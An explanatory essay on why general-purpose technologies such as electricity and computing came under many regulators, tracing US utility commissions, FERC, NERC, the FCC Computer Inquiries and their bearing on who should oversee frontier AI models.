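# Why General-Purpose Technologies Resist Single-Agency Oversight

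## What is a general-purpose technology, and what are the ways to oversee one?

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors of the economy use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those sectors. Electricity, computing and biotechnology are the standard modern examples. Governments regulate many uses of each, but none of the three came under a single regulator responsible for every use. With electricity, for example, separate bodies set the rules for power lines, kettles and pacemakers.

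One explanation for why several agencies share oversight of older general-purpose technologies is that such technologies have too many different uses for one agency to govern. This matters now because lawmakers are deciding who should oversee the most capable AI models. If the explanation is right, a single AI regulator is probably a poor choice. Otherwise, the divided oversight of older technologies may be mostly an accident of timing and politics, and it offers much less guidance for AI policy.

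### Which technologies count

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in a paper that first circulated in 1992 and was published in a journal in 1995. Growth theory had mostly treated technology as a single number in an equation for national output. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg defined general-purpose technologies by three properties: they are pervasive, they can keep improving, and they lead to complementary inventions. Those inventions can in turn lead to improvements in the original technology. *Pervasive Enough?* (Korzinov and Savin, 2016) gives the example of semiconductors, whose improvement led to a stream of portable devices, while new devices stimulated work on better chips.

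Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar give a more demanding definition in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*. They define a general-purpose technology as a single generic technology that is recognisable as the same thing throughout its life. It starts with much room for improvement and eventually becomes widely used, with many different uses and many spillovers (effects on other techniques). Electricity is widely used and has many uses, unlike the toothbrush, which is widely used but has few.

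The three-masted sailing ship is a hard case for this definition. A ship essentially does one thing, which is to move things from place to place. But it moved nearly everything, it also served as a warship and carried messages, and the ocean trade it made possible led merchants to develop joint-stock companies and marine insurance. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, doubted that ships count as general-purpose technologies. He argued that electrical power and microprocessors go directly into the making of other goods, whereas a ship or a printing press yields one final output, however many purposes that output serves. If ships qualify, the screw arguably should too, since it goes into almost every mechanical device.

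Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, who wrote the book, answered this sort of objection in a later review of the field, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. It lists six characteristics of a general-purpose technology, one of which is the absence of close substitutes. Screws and felt-tip pens fail this test, while the sailing ship passes because it had no rival on the oceans until the iron steamship. Researchers at the University of Warwick object in *Economic Impacts of Deployments of Major Infrastructure* that nearly every accepted example has substitutes, and that the gas and electricity industries fought hard over the household market in the 1930s. Bekar and colleagues accept that the boundary is a matter of degree. Of their two definitions, they prefer the broad one, which requires only wide use across most of the economy, to the narrow one, which requires many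 uses.

The choice between a broad and a narrow definition matters for oversight, which growth economists had no reason to consider. The broad definition includes technologies with one generic use, such as railways, motor vehicles and aeroplanes. A legislature can assign a single field of activity, such as shipping, to one agency without much difficulty, so these technologies are possible counterexamples to the claim that general-purpose technologies resist single-agency oversight. The narrow definition requires many unrelated uses, so any technology that qualifies must span many fields, which makes part of the claim true by definition. Electricity, computing and biotechnology meet both definitions, so they are a fairer test.

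Bekar and colleagues observe that the electronic computer was plainly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and plainly was one by 1990, with no clear date when it became one. Some people saw the potential of biotechnology early, but the spread of computers and the internet came as a surprise. A legislature that wants to assign oversight at the start may therefore have to do so before anyone can tell how widely the technology will be used.

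In 2011 the economic historian Alexander Field challenged the category itself, asking whether steam, electricity and information technology have enough in common to share a label. Bekar and colleagues reply that the label is useful for modeling growth, much as "oligopoly" is useful for modeling markets whose firms differ in many ways. That is a fair defense of the label in growth theory, but technologies with similar economics don't necessarily need similar regulators. The only way to find out whether they do is to study their regulatory histories.

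It is now a little clearer whether AI is a general-purpose technology. An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, concludes that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) has considerable potential to qualify. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* and call their evidence suggestive. They have strong figures on improvement, with the cost of training a model of a given size halving about every eight months through 2024. Estimates of how widely AI is used vary with the firms surveyed. A representative US Census Bureau survey found about 17 per cent of firms using AI of any kind in March 2026, while a McKinsey survey weighted towards large corporations had reported 88 per cent a few months earlier.

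Frontier AI is a smaller category within this one, made up of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of developers make these models, and a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

### One motor, three regulators

Rules can apply to a general-purpose technology at three layers: its inputs, the core technology, and its applications. Take the electric motor, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng has used in *Blenders Versus Bombs* to argue against regulating AI models. The inputs are whatever people need to make or run a motor, such as copper wire, magnets and current. The core technology is the motor itself, together with the knowledge of how to turn current into motion. The applications are the things people build around it. In early factories, for example, giving each machine its own motor let owners arrange the machines in the order of the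 work, instead of crowding those that used the most power around a central steam-driven shaft.

In the United States, the same motor falls under a different federal agency depending on whether it is used in a blender, a car or a dialysis machine.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees blenders. The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2011), the staff's compilation of the Commission's founding statute, defines a consumer product as any article, "or component part thereof", for consumers to use around a home or school, or in recreation. The definition excludes motor vehicles, medical devices, aircraft, most boats, food, drugs, pesticides and tobacco.

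The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates cars. Its rule on electric vehicles, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; FMVSS No. 305a Electric-Powered Vehicles*, replaces an older standard on electrolyte spills and electric shock, covers both light and heavy vehicles, and includes performance requirements for the battery that drives the wheels. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates dialysis machines. The entry for home dialysis systems in its *Product Classification* describes a complex machine of pumps, monitors and tubing but does not mention the motors that turn the pumps.

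None of these agencies is responsible for motors as such, but each examines them only as far as the products it regulates require. The CPSC's statute covers component parts, and NHTSA's standard covers some of the powertrain.

The three cases also show the powers that any regulator needs. An agency's jurisdiction is the set of people, products or activities that the law gives it authority over. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018) explains that the definition of "consumer product" largely determines the CPSC's jurisdiction. To regulate something new, an agency has to find wording in an existing law that covers it, called a statutory hook, or wait for the legislature to act.

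Rule-making power is the authority to issue binding requirements for everyone in a class without returning to the legislature each time. NHTSA used it for the electric vehicle standard. The CPSC can use it to set a safety standard for a product or to ban the product as hazardous.

A licence is permission that a person or firm must get before doing something, and the body that grants it can refuse or attach conditions. The FDA's review of dialysis machines works in much the same way. A maker must notify the agency before selling a machine, and under FDA guidance the notice should include enough information to judge whether the machine is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. A blender manufacturer can sell a new model without permission from the CPSC, which regulates blenders through standards, bans and recalls.

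### Sector regulators, horizontal agencies and input controls

A sector regulator oversees one field of activity, such as medicines, aviation or banking, whatever technology people use in it. It regulates the uses of a technology within that field. For example, NHTSA regulated cars and the FDA regulated medical devices long before either dealt with software, and they take up a new technology when it appears in something they already oversee.

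A horizontal agency is responsible for one technology, or for one kind of harm, across all sectors. An agency for a technology acts on the core, so it would examine a motor before anyone knew whether it was going into a blender or a car. An agency for a kind of harm, such as a data-protection authority, acts on many applications at once. The CPSC is only partly horizontal. It covers one kind of harm, unreasonable risk of injury, across an enormous range of goods, but its statute excludes fields that already had regulators.

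An input control is a rule on something people need to make or use a technology, such as a material, a piece of equipment or computing power. An agency still has to administer the rule by issuing permits and inspecting shipments, and that agency may otherwise have nothing to do with the technology.

Some rules mention an input without controlling it. For example, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of *SB 1047*, a bill on frontier AI that the governor vetoed in 2024, says the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill used this threshold to determine which models were large enough for their developers to have duties, and those duties belonged to the core layer.

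A country can easily combine these forms by leaving applications to sector regulators, controlling one dangerous input, and giving a horizontal agency a few tasks the others don't cover. Having a horizontal agency therefore doesn't mean that one agency governs the technology.

### Where the hazard arises

Whether a regulator at one layer can oversee a technology effectively depends a good deal on where the harm comes from. A use-specific hazard is a harm that depends on where and how people use the technology. For example, a motor that stalls in a blender is an inconvenience, but the same fault in a dialysis machine stops the pump that moves a patient's blood. An inspector couldn't tell from the motor alone whether a stall would be dangerous.

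A source hazard is a harm that arises from the core technology itself, whatever its later use. For example, a laboratory might engineer a microbe that infects its staff, whether the laboratory was developing a vaccine or a detergent. Because the harm happens before there is a product, a regulator of medicines or cleaning products would be too late to prevent it.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) show in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* how widely the hazards of one AI model can vary with its use. The same model can write children's stories, which may contain unsuitable material; draft legal documents, where it may invent facts or expose a client's secrets; and write software, where it may introduce security holes. Rules on the model have to ignore the details that make each use risky. They rely instead on technical properties, such as the model's size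 or the computing power behind it, which are easy to measure but often poor guides to harm. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

The argument is persuasive for the kind of hazards they describe, which all appear when a technology is used. It applies much less to source hazards, because there the core technology is the right thing to focus on and a rule on it need not be shallow. Much of the disagreement over AI regulators stems from differing views on what share of the danger comes from source hazards.

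### What "resist" could mean

Single-agency oversight means that one public body holds the main rule-making and enforcement powers over a technology in all its uses. This is a strict definition, and the CPSC would not meet it even for motors. When a technology is said to "resist" such oversight, the resistance comes from legislatures, courts, firms and rival agencies. The claim could mean any of three things, and the following sections test each one.

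"Resist" could mean that nobody ever creates the single agency. This version of the claim is the easiest to check, but it provides the weakest evidence about technology because legislatures have their own reasons for dividing authority. An agency may be missing because no one proposed it, because an industry lobbied against it, or because existing regulators had already claimed the area. Its absence supports the claim only if the technology's breadth caused it.

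It could mean that a government creates the agency and the agency fails, in the sense that the government abolishes it or it cannot write and enforce rules across the uses in its charge. Here too, the failure may have nothing to do with what the agency regulates. The CPSC lost its quorum, the number of commissioners it needs to act, and regained it only in September 2026, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026), but nobody would attribute that to the generality of household goods.

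Or it could mean that the agency survives only by giving up uses until it resembles a sector regulator. Congress can also narrow an agency's remit itself. In 1976, four years after creating the CPSC, it barred the Commission from any ruling that restricts the making or sale of firearms or ammunition. This is probably the most interesting reading and the easiest to abuse, because a defender of the claim can say that any successful agency had a narrow remit all along. Guarding against that requires comparing what the agency covered at its founding with what it covered later, and checking whether someone else took over the uses it gave up.

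## How is electricity regulated, and why by so many bodies?

Governments first regulated electricity because its wires ran along public streets. In the 1880s, a company that wanted to light an American city needed the city's permission to hang cables over the roads or bury them underneath. City councils treated electric companies much like gas companies and had no particular reason to ask what customers did with the current.

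Electricity's core technology is generating and delivering current. The inputs include fuel and copper, and the applications are everything people connect to the supply. Over about 120 years, Americans put different bodies in charge of prices, wiring, appliances and blackouts, usually in response to a particular problem.

| What the rules cover | Who makes or enforces them | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
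| Retail prices and local service | State utility commissions | Wisconsin and New York laws of 1907 |
| Wholesale prices and interstate transmission | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the successor to the Federal Power Commission | Federal Power Act, 1935 |
| Wiring in buildings | States and cities, using a privately written code | First edition of the code, 1897 |
| Electrical safety at work | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Act of 1970 |
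| Household appliances | CPSC | Act of 1972 |
| Electrical medical devices | FDA | Amendments of 1976 |
| Reliability of the main grid | North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), under FERC | Energy Policy Act, 2005 |

### City franchises and state commissions

Cities gave electric companies permission to use the streets by granting them franchises. Geddes's *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation* dates the era of city control from 1879 to 1907. Cities often granted overlapping franchises to several companies and relied on competition to keep prices down. Some cities ended up with torn-up streets, idle wires and bankrupt firms, while in others officials took bribes to protect a favoured company.

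Cities were a sensible place to regulate electricity at first, because early stations could serve only nearby customers. The stations produced direct current, which loses voltage quickly over distance, and copper wire was expensive. By about 1900 the industry was moving to alternating current. Transformers can raise its voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again at the other end, so one large station could supply several towns, each with its own council to satisfy. Lyon and Wilson (2012) calculate in *Capture or contract* that by 1917 the most economical size of station produced at least 200,000 megawatt-hours a year, enough for about 712,000 average customers, which they put at a third of an average state's population. The true share was probably larger, because one household account usually served several people.

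In June 1898 Samuel Insull, head of the Chicago Edison Company and president of the industry's trade association, told the association's annual convention that each territory should have a single electricity supplier. In exchange, public bodies would fix the supplier's charges at "cost plus a reasonable profit". *The Insull Speech of 1898* (Bradley, 2010) reprints the text. Insull argued that competition made investors demand higher interest, and that competing companies eventually merged anyway, leaving customers to pay for two sets of equipment. Since interest was the largest part of the cost of electricity, he said, a secure monopoly would be cheaper.

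The speech left open which public bodies should do this. Insull later campaigned for state commissions, and McDonald's *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* (1958) describes the campaign as hard-fought and effective. Most other utility heads opposed him at first, according to Bradley, but they also faced a movement for cities to own the power stations, and regulation was easier to accept. Massachusetts had already put electric companies under a state board with limited powers in 1887, so Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Sam Insull* (2018) is too generous in crediting Insull with having "literally created" the American system of regulated monopolies.

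Wisconsin and New York created powerful state commissions in 1907. Some histories give the date as 1905 because New York set up a gas and electricity commission that year. Lyon and Wilson count 29 of the 48 states as regulating electric utilities by 1915.

Historians disagree about why the change came so fast. Troesken (1994), in *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation*, describes three explanations: that state commissions protected consumers from monopoly, that they protected companies from hostile cities, or that they reassured both sides enough to invest in equipment that neither could move or resell. He studies gas in Chicago, where the city council ordered the gas companies in 1900 to cut their price from $1.00 to $0.75 per thousand cubic feet, and a shareholder sued. A federal court held in 1904 that the city could not do this without a grant of power from the state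 legislature, which gave it that power the next year. In 1913 Illinois moved the power to a state commission. Troesken's evidence fits the view that producers lobbied for the state commission to escape city regulation.

The companies also tried to influence public opinion. *Using Public Policy-Making to Lock-In an Industry Structure* (McGuire and Granovetter, 1999) found that utility leaders had used their connections and resources to shape a supposedly neutral study of private and public utilities, which the National Civic Federation ran from 1905 to 1907.

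Wisconsin's law became a model for other states. According to Geddes, it let the commission set rates, decide whether a new company could enter a market, and control new capacity and the issue of shares and bonds. None of these powers covered the customer's side of the meter. The utility could not choose among uses either, because it had to meet all demand at the approved price. When engineers from the state commissions met at the Bureau of Standards in March 1924, the first paper after the opening address was about valuing utilities and setting their rates.

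A commission with this remit could oversee every sale of electricity in its state without knowing anything about motors or medicine, because it was not responsible for regulating the many uses of electricity.

### The argument for a single supplier

Insull's bargain depends on electricity being a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Suppose a town has 1,000 homes. The wires and power station cost $100,000 a year no matter how many homes connect, and fuel costs $50 a year per home. If one company serves every home, it spends $150,000, or $150 per home. If two companies each build a full network and win half the homes, each spends $125,000, or $250 per home, for the same electricity.

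Without a rival, however, the single company can charge well above $150, so the usual remedy is an exclusive franchise with a regulated price. Joskow (1975), in *Regulatory Activities by Government Agencies*, explains why that price is hard to choose. Economists generally want the price to equal marginal cost, the cost of supplying a little more, which in this town is $50 per home. But at $50 the company loses $100,000 a year. Commissions have normally set the price at average cost instead, $150 here, and accepted that some households willing to pay between $50 and $150 would go without.

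The economist Harold Demsetz objected in 1968 that a natural monopoly may not need a regulator. The town could auction the right to be its only supplier, and if enough companies bid, the price would fall towards $150. Oliver Williamson and Victor Goldberg replied that these contracts are hard to write and administer. Fuel prices and equipment change over the life of a contract, so somebody has to keep adjusting the terms, which looks a lot like regulation.

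Whichever side is right, the argument is about the cost of wires and power stations. It may justify a body that controls the price of electricity, but it gives that body no reason to regulate toasters, which many competing factories can make cheaply.

### Did the commissions lower prices?

For half a century economists mostly assumed that state commissions lowered electricity prices. Stigler and Friedland's *What Can Regulators Regulate* was the first statistical test, in 1962. About a third of the states still had no commission in 1920, so they could compare prices in states with and without one in the early 1920s. After allowing for differences in income, urbanisation, fuel prices and the share of cheap hydroelectric power, they found that prices in the regulated states differed by less than 5 per cent, and the difference was statistically weak.

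The published figure was wrong because of two errors in how Stigler and Friedland entered their data, which the economist Sam Peltzman describes in Chicago Booth Review (1993). They coded the regulated states as 10 instead of 1, which made the estimated effect ten times too small, and they used common logarithms instead of natural ones, which shrank it by a further factor of about 2.3. With both errors corrected, the estimate is that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half. This estimate is still statistically weak and can't rule out that regulation had no effect, but it is no evidence that regulators were powerless, which is how many readers interpreted the original.

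The comparison was also weak because cities in states without a commission still regulated utilities through franchises. Gregg Jarrell's 1978 study therefore compared states that adopted commissions early with those that adopted them later. Geddes reports that the early adopters started with prices 45 per cent lower and profits 30 per cent lower, and that the change to state regulation was associated with rises of 25 per cent in prices and 40 per cent in profits. Prices were falling nearly everywhere at the time, and Lyon and Wilson describe the same result as a slower fall. Jarrell concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, meaning that the commissions served the companies they were supposed to control.

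Higher prices could also have been needed to get companies to invest, if city politicians had been extorting money from them. Lyon and Wilson tested this with census data from 1902 to 1937. Companies should have built more capacity if commissions made investment safer, but less if the companies had captured the commissions, because they would have kept prices high and sold less.

Utilities built less capacity under state regulation. One estimate implies that, without it, capacity in the average regulated state would have been 75 per cent higher by 1937. The figure is 195 per cent for fast-growing California and 2 per cent for slow-growing New Hampshire. The direction of the effect is the same across several models, but its size is much less certain, since some estimates are only marginally significant and the 1937 figures project them over decades.

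Using data over time, *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity* (Upadhyaya and Mixon, 1995) also found that regulators tended to respond to the firms. That changed in the 1970s, when fuel and construction costs rose and consumers organised. Geddes describes commissions refusing price increases that utilities needed to cover their costs. In *Regulation in Theory and Practice*, Joskow and Noll (1981) admitted that economists had failed "after a century of trying" to agree on whether governments should regulate monopolies at all.

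In these studies, the problem is that commissions were too close to the one industry they regulated, and a narrow remit may well make that more likely. None of the studies attributes the problem to the variety of electricity's uses.

### The sale that no state could regulate

State commissions had difficulty regulating electricity once power lines crossed state borders. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Company* (1927). In 1917 the Narragansett company of Rhode Island agreed to supply electricity to the Attleboro company of Massachusetts at a fixed rate for twenty years. Attleboro then dismantled its own generating plant. Narragansett's costs rose, and by 1924 it was losing money on the contract. Rhode Island's commission approved a higher rate, which in practice applied only to Attleboro.

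The Court struck down the increase. In two earlier natural gas cases, it had let a state regulate the price households paid for gas from another state, but not the price a pipeline company charged local distributors. Attleboro bought power to resell, so its purchase was interstate commerce of national concern. If Rhode Island could raise the rate to protect its own consumers, Massachusetts could lower it to protect Attleboro's. Only Congress could regulate the sale, and it had passed no law to do so.

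Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He pointed out that Attleboro took less than 3 per cent of Narragansett's output, and he thought a state could act against unfair prices when Congress had not legislated. The dispute was small, as he said, but the majority's worry about two states setting one price would have grown as companies built longer lines. In the meantime nobody had authority over such sales, a situation lawyers came to call the Attleboro gap.

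Congress closed this regulatory gap in August 1935 with the Federal Power Act, which gave the Federal Power Commission authority over interstate transmission and interstate wholesale sales (sales for resale). Under the U.S. Code's *Declaration of policy; application of subchapter*, federal regulation extends "only to those matters which are not subject to regulation by the States". States kept authority over retail sales and local distribution, along with most oversight of power stations, except those that need a federal licence, such as nuclear plants. Most utilities owned by cities, states or the federal government fell outside the new system.

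Courts have had to settle the boundary between federal and state authority ever since. The U.S. Supreme Court (1945) treated "local distribution" as a legal limit on the federal commission. In 1953 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld federal control of the rates a California company charged the Navy and a Nevada county for power they resold. FERC (2020) still starts from the 1935 wording when it decides how far its authority extends.

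Two regulators can be involved in pricing a household's electricity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees the price at which a generator in another state sells to the local utility, and the state commission oversees what the utility charges the household. This division comes from the U.S. Constitution and the size of the network, not from any difference in how the electricity is used.

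### How insurers came to write the safety rules

Fire insurers wanted safe wiring because they paid when a building burned. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurance companies, issued rules for electrical installations. An insurer could refuse to cover a badly wired building or charge its owner more, so the rules had force without a statute. Other groups wrote their own codes, and by the mid-1890s several were in use. Insurers, engineers and manufacturers combined them in 1897 into the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association, a private non-profit body, has sponsored since 1911.

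Insurers also needed to know which products were safe. William Merrill, an electrical engineer who had inspected installations at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, opened a testing laboratory in 1894 with insurers' support. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which writes product standards, tests samples and lets manufacturers put its mark on products that pass.

The code becomes law when a state or city adopts a particular edition, and state or local inspectors then check new wiring against it. Private committees therefore write rules that public officials enforce. The association issues a new edition every three years, but governments adopt it at their own pace, so neighbouring states often enforce different editions. Missouri has no statewide code and leaves the decision to its cities and counties.

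The code largely stops at the socket. Congress later gave three agencies powers over the things people plug in. It created OSHA in 1970 to oversee workplaces and the CPSC in 1972 to oversee consumer products, and in 1976 it strengthened the FDA's authority over medical devices. Congress was dealing with injuries at work, dangerous goods and unsafe medical equipment in general. Electricity was one cause of harm among many, so there was little reason to give it to a separate body.

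Limits on leakage current, the small current that escapes from a device into whoever touches it, show why the dividing line falls where it does. American standards let many household appliances leak up to half a milliampere, which a person barely feels. The international standard for medical equipment that connects directly to the heart allows 10 microamperes in normal operation, a fiftieth as much, because even a tiny current there can disturb the heartbeat. Like the stalled dialysis pump, this hazard comes from the device's particular use.

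The agencies rely heavily on private standards. OSHA based its first electrical rules, in 1971, on the National Electrical Code, and it accepts tests by UL and other laboratories that it recognises. Since 1981 the CPSC has had to rely on a voluntary standard when the standard would deal adequately with a risk and most manufacturers are likely to follow it. For example, a hair dryer that falls into a bath can kill even when it is switched off. UL's standard began to require protection against this in 1987 and extended the requirement in 1991 to dryers that are switched on. In 2011 the CPSC declared dryers without such protection a substantial hazard, which made it easier to recall them and stop imports.

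Dividing regulation among several agencies is less wasteful than it looks, because they share much of the same technical work, which private bodies had begun decades before the agencies existed. The weakness is that manufacturers and other interested companies sit on the committees that write the standards, and a public agency that wants a stricter rule must first show that the voluntary standard falls short.

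### Blackouts and the body that polices the grid

A blackout starts in the grid and affects every user at once, whatever they use the power for. It is therefore a source hazard, and the United States eventually made one body responsible for regulating it.

In November 1965 a wrongly set protective relay in Ontario started a blackout that cut power to about 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. Congress considered a federal reliability law, but in 1968 the utilities formed their own organization, NERC, then called the National Electric Reliability Council. Its operating policies called for, among other things, a system that could survive the sudden loss of any one major line or generator. Compliance was voluntary and depended on pressure from other utilities.

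That pressure was strongest among neighbouring monopolies that helped one another in emergencies. In the 1990s, federal policy encouraged competition in wholesale power, and companies that were now rivals had less reason to bear costs for the common good. A federal advisory panel recommended mandatory standards in 1998, but Congress did not enact them.

On 14 August 2003 an alarm system failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, and operators didn't realise they were losing lines. Three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut down within about forty minutes. Their power shifted to other lines and overloaded them. Shortly after four o'clock the failure spread across eight states and Ontario, cutting power to about 50 million people. An American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and others had violated several of NERC's policies, but NERC had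 no power to fine them. The task force's first recommendation was that governments make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties.

In the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, Congress directed FERC to certify one organisation to write and enforce standards for the bulk power system, the network of large generators and high-voltage lines. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and the first 83 standards, including one on trimming trees near power lines, became enforceable in June 2007. NERC became a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. Some proposals for regulating AI follow the same pattern.

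NERC drafts each standard with industry experts and sends it to FERC. FERC can approve it, send it back, or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it cannot write the standard itself. NERC and its regional bodies investigate violations and propose fines, which FERC can review. In 2009, for example, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. Grid users pay for this oversight through their electricity bills. A private body also suits a network that crosses the Canadian border, because Canadian provinces can adopt NERC's standards but would be unlikely to accept orders from an American agency.

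The reliability law covers utilities that FERC otherwise cannot regulate, including city-owned ones, but under the U.S. Code, following a reliability rule does not put them under FERC's authority for any other purpose. The standards don't cover local distribution, where most ordinary power cuts begin, and neither NERC nor FERC can use the law to order anyone to build a power station.

Texas showed how much harm a gap in the standards can do. After a cold spell caused blackouts there in 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended that power plants prepare better for winter, but the advice was not binding. In February 2021 a worse freeze shut down plants and gas supplies, more than 4 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. Mandatory cold-weather standards followed. North America had no cascading failure as large as the 2003 blackout in the twenty years after it,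 but such failures are so rare that this is weak evidence of whether mandatory standards work.

### Britain without the state line

Britain is a useful comparison because it had no state commissions and no equivalent of the Attleboro problem. Under the Electric Lighting Act of 1882, the Board of Trade, a government department, could authorise companies or local authorities to supply an area, and a local authority could buy out a company after 21 years. Investors disliked the short term, and Parliament doubled it to 42 years in 1888. A professional body, the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians, published rules for safe wiring in 1882, and its successor still helps write the national wiring standard.

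By the 1920s Britain had hundreds of small suppliers using different voltages and frequencies. The Electricity (Supply) Act of 1926 created the Central Electricity Board to build a national grid, buy power from the most efficient stations and sell it to local suppliers. Parliament nationalised the industry in 1948, and it stayed in public ownership until privatisation began in 1990.

Even during those decades, the public bodies that ran the electricity supply did not govern every use of it. Factory inspectors enforced electrical safety at work under regulations from 1908. Today Ofgem regulates the energy market, the Health and Safety Executive covers workplaces, and other bodies handle appliances and medical devices. Britain could bring its grid under one national body in 1926 partly because no constitutional division prevented it, which suggests that the American split between state and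 federal price regulators has little to do with how people use electricity. Both countries separated supplying electricity from overseeing its uses, so that separation probably has a more general cause.

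## Why did computing never get a regulator of its own?

Nearly every American state set up a commission to control the price of electricity, because most customers could buy it from only one company. IBM sold most of the large computers in the 1960s, but other firms competed with it. The US Justice Department treated IBM's dominance as an antitrust matter, filing a lawsuit in 1969 and dropping it in 1982. The government restricted exports of powerful computers, but no commission set their price at home.

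The United States came closest to creating a regulator for computing when computers began to use telephone lines, and again when they began to hold files on millions of people. The agencies that already regulated aircraft, cars and medical devices also regulated the software inside them.

### Computers on the telephone line

In the mid-1960s, companies were starting to rent out time on large computers to customers who connected by telephone. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated interstate telephone and telegraph companies as common carriers, which must carry anyone's messages on the same published terms. It was unclear whether a firm whose computer passed messages between customers was also a common carrier. In 1965 this question held up Bunker-Ramo, which supplied stock prices to brokers over leased lines. It wanted to let the brokers send each other messages as well, but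 Western Union refused to provide the lines.

Bernard Strassburg ran the FCC bureau responsible for telephone companies. According to the online History of Computer Communications, he told computer professionals in October 1966 that three issues were unsettled: which firms could enter which business, what the lines would cost, and how to keep information private. The FCC opened a public inquiry the next month. Dunn's *Policy Issues Presented by the Interdependence of Computer and Communications Services* reports that more than sixty organisations sent in over 3,000 pages. The FCC brought in the Stanford Research Institute to review them.

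This inquiry, later called Computer I, could in principle have ended with the FCC controlling the price of any computing that a firm sold over a wire. In 1971 the FCC decided to regulate much less, as the D.C. Circuit recounted in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982). The FCC regulated a service if the computer switched messages or circuits, and it left data processing to the market. So it regulated the service if a bank sent a payment instruction to another branch through a switching computer, but not if the bank sent its payroll to a distant computer that calculated everyone's wages. The FCC judged services that did both case by case, according to which function predominated.

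The FCC also worried about telephone companies entering the computer business. Regulators let a telephone company charge enough to cover its costs and earn a profit. Suppose the company buys a computer for $1 million and uses it half the time to switch calls and half the time to process other firms' payrolls. If it assigns $900,000 of the cost to the telephone side, its telephone customers pay $400,000 of the payroll side's share, and the company can undercut other payroll firms. The FCC therefore required carriers to keep their data processing in a separate business, under a rule called "maximum separation".

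In 1971, the FCC chose not to regulate data processing because many firms competed to sell it. A product with a single use, such as wheat, can also have a competitive market, so the decision is weak evidence that computing never got its own regulator because it has many uses.

### Why the FCC had to redraw the line

The FCC's 1971 distinction between communications and data processing soon broke down. Terminals on customers' desks, such as AT&T's Dataspeed 40/4, began to process data as well as send it, and so did the computers inside the network. The FCC opened a second inquiry in 1976 and concluded that it could not find a lasting boundary between the two activities. As the D.C. Circuit described it, the FCC could regulate either every service that combined them or none. The FCC chose to regulate none of them. Regulating all of them would have meant reversing the 1971 policy and testing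 whether the Communications Act gave it that power over data processing.

In 1980, the FCC drew a new line between basic and enhanced services. A basic service moves the customer's information from one place to another. An enhanced service also uses a computer to do something more, such as change the information's content or let the customer search a database. The FCC kept its price rules for basic services and dropped them for enhanced services and for equipment on the customer's premises, including telephones. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission’s Computer Inquiries*, describes the change as a move from classifying technologies to classifying services. A carrier could now put any computer inside the network without changing its legal status, as long as the customer was buying only transmission.

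Even so, people disagreed about where particular services belonged. FCC commissioner James Quello thought the definition of "basic" was too narrow. His example was voice storage, which telephone networks had offered for years and which involved no processing that a customer would notice. Decades later, by contrast, a former FCC staff member who had worked on these rules argued in Marcus Spectrum's *Net neutrality* that today's broadband would count as basic under the 1980 definition, because it delivers emails and films in the form in which they were sent. Congress wrote a similar distinction into the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The FCC moved broadband to the regulated side in 2015, reversed that decision in 2018 and restored it in 2024. A federal court struck down the 2024 change in January 2025.

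State commissions also objected in 1980 because they wanted to keep regulating telephone equipment. The FCC preempted them, displacing state law with federal law, on the ground that people use the same telephone for local and long-distance calls. The D.C. Circuit upheld the preemption, which left customer equipment with no state or federal price regulator.

The third inquiry, which reached its main decision in 1986, dealt with the safeguards against unfair competition. The FCC said it had generally allowed AT&T and the regional Bell companies to sell enhanced services only through separate subsidiaries. It now proposed to rely on accounting rules and on giving rivals fair access to the network. An appeals court threw out the decision in 1990, and the FCC spent years revising it.

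Computer II is better evidence than Computer I that a general-purpose technology is hard to regulate, but it doesn't clearly count against a single agency. The FCC had trouble separating a regulated field from an unregulated one, and it got rid of the problem by regulating less. An agency in charge of both fields would have had less need to separate them.

The legal scholar Kevin Werbach argues in *The Federal Computer Commission* (2005) that computing did not escape regulation, because FCC rules apply to every personal computer. The FCC controls what people can plug into the telephone network, limits radio interference from computers, and required television sets to include a chip that lets parents block programmes. Werbach thinks these rules have mostly helped the industry, and that communications and computing have been merging.

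All of these rules concern computers as things that communicate or emit radio waves. The FCC has not regulated the accuracy of payroll programs or the fairness of credit files. In 2005, the D.C. Circuit struck down an FCC rule that would have required every device able to receive digital television, including computers, to contain copy-protection technology. The court held that the Communications Act did not give the FCC authority over what a device does after the transmission has ended.

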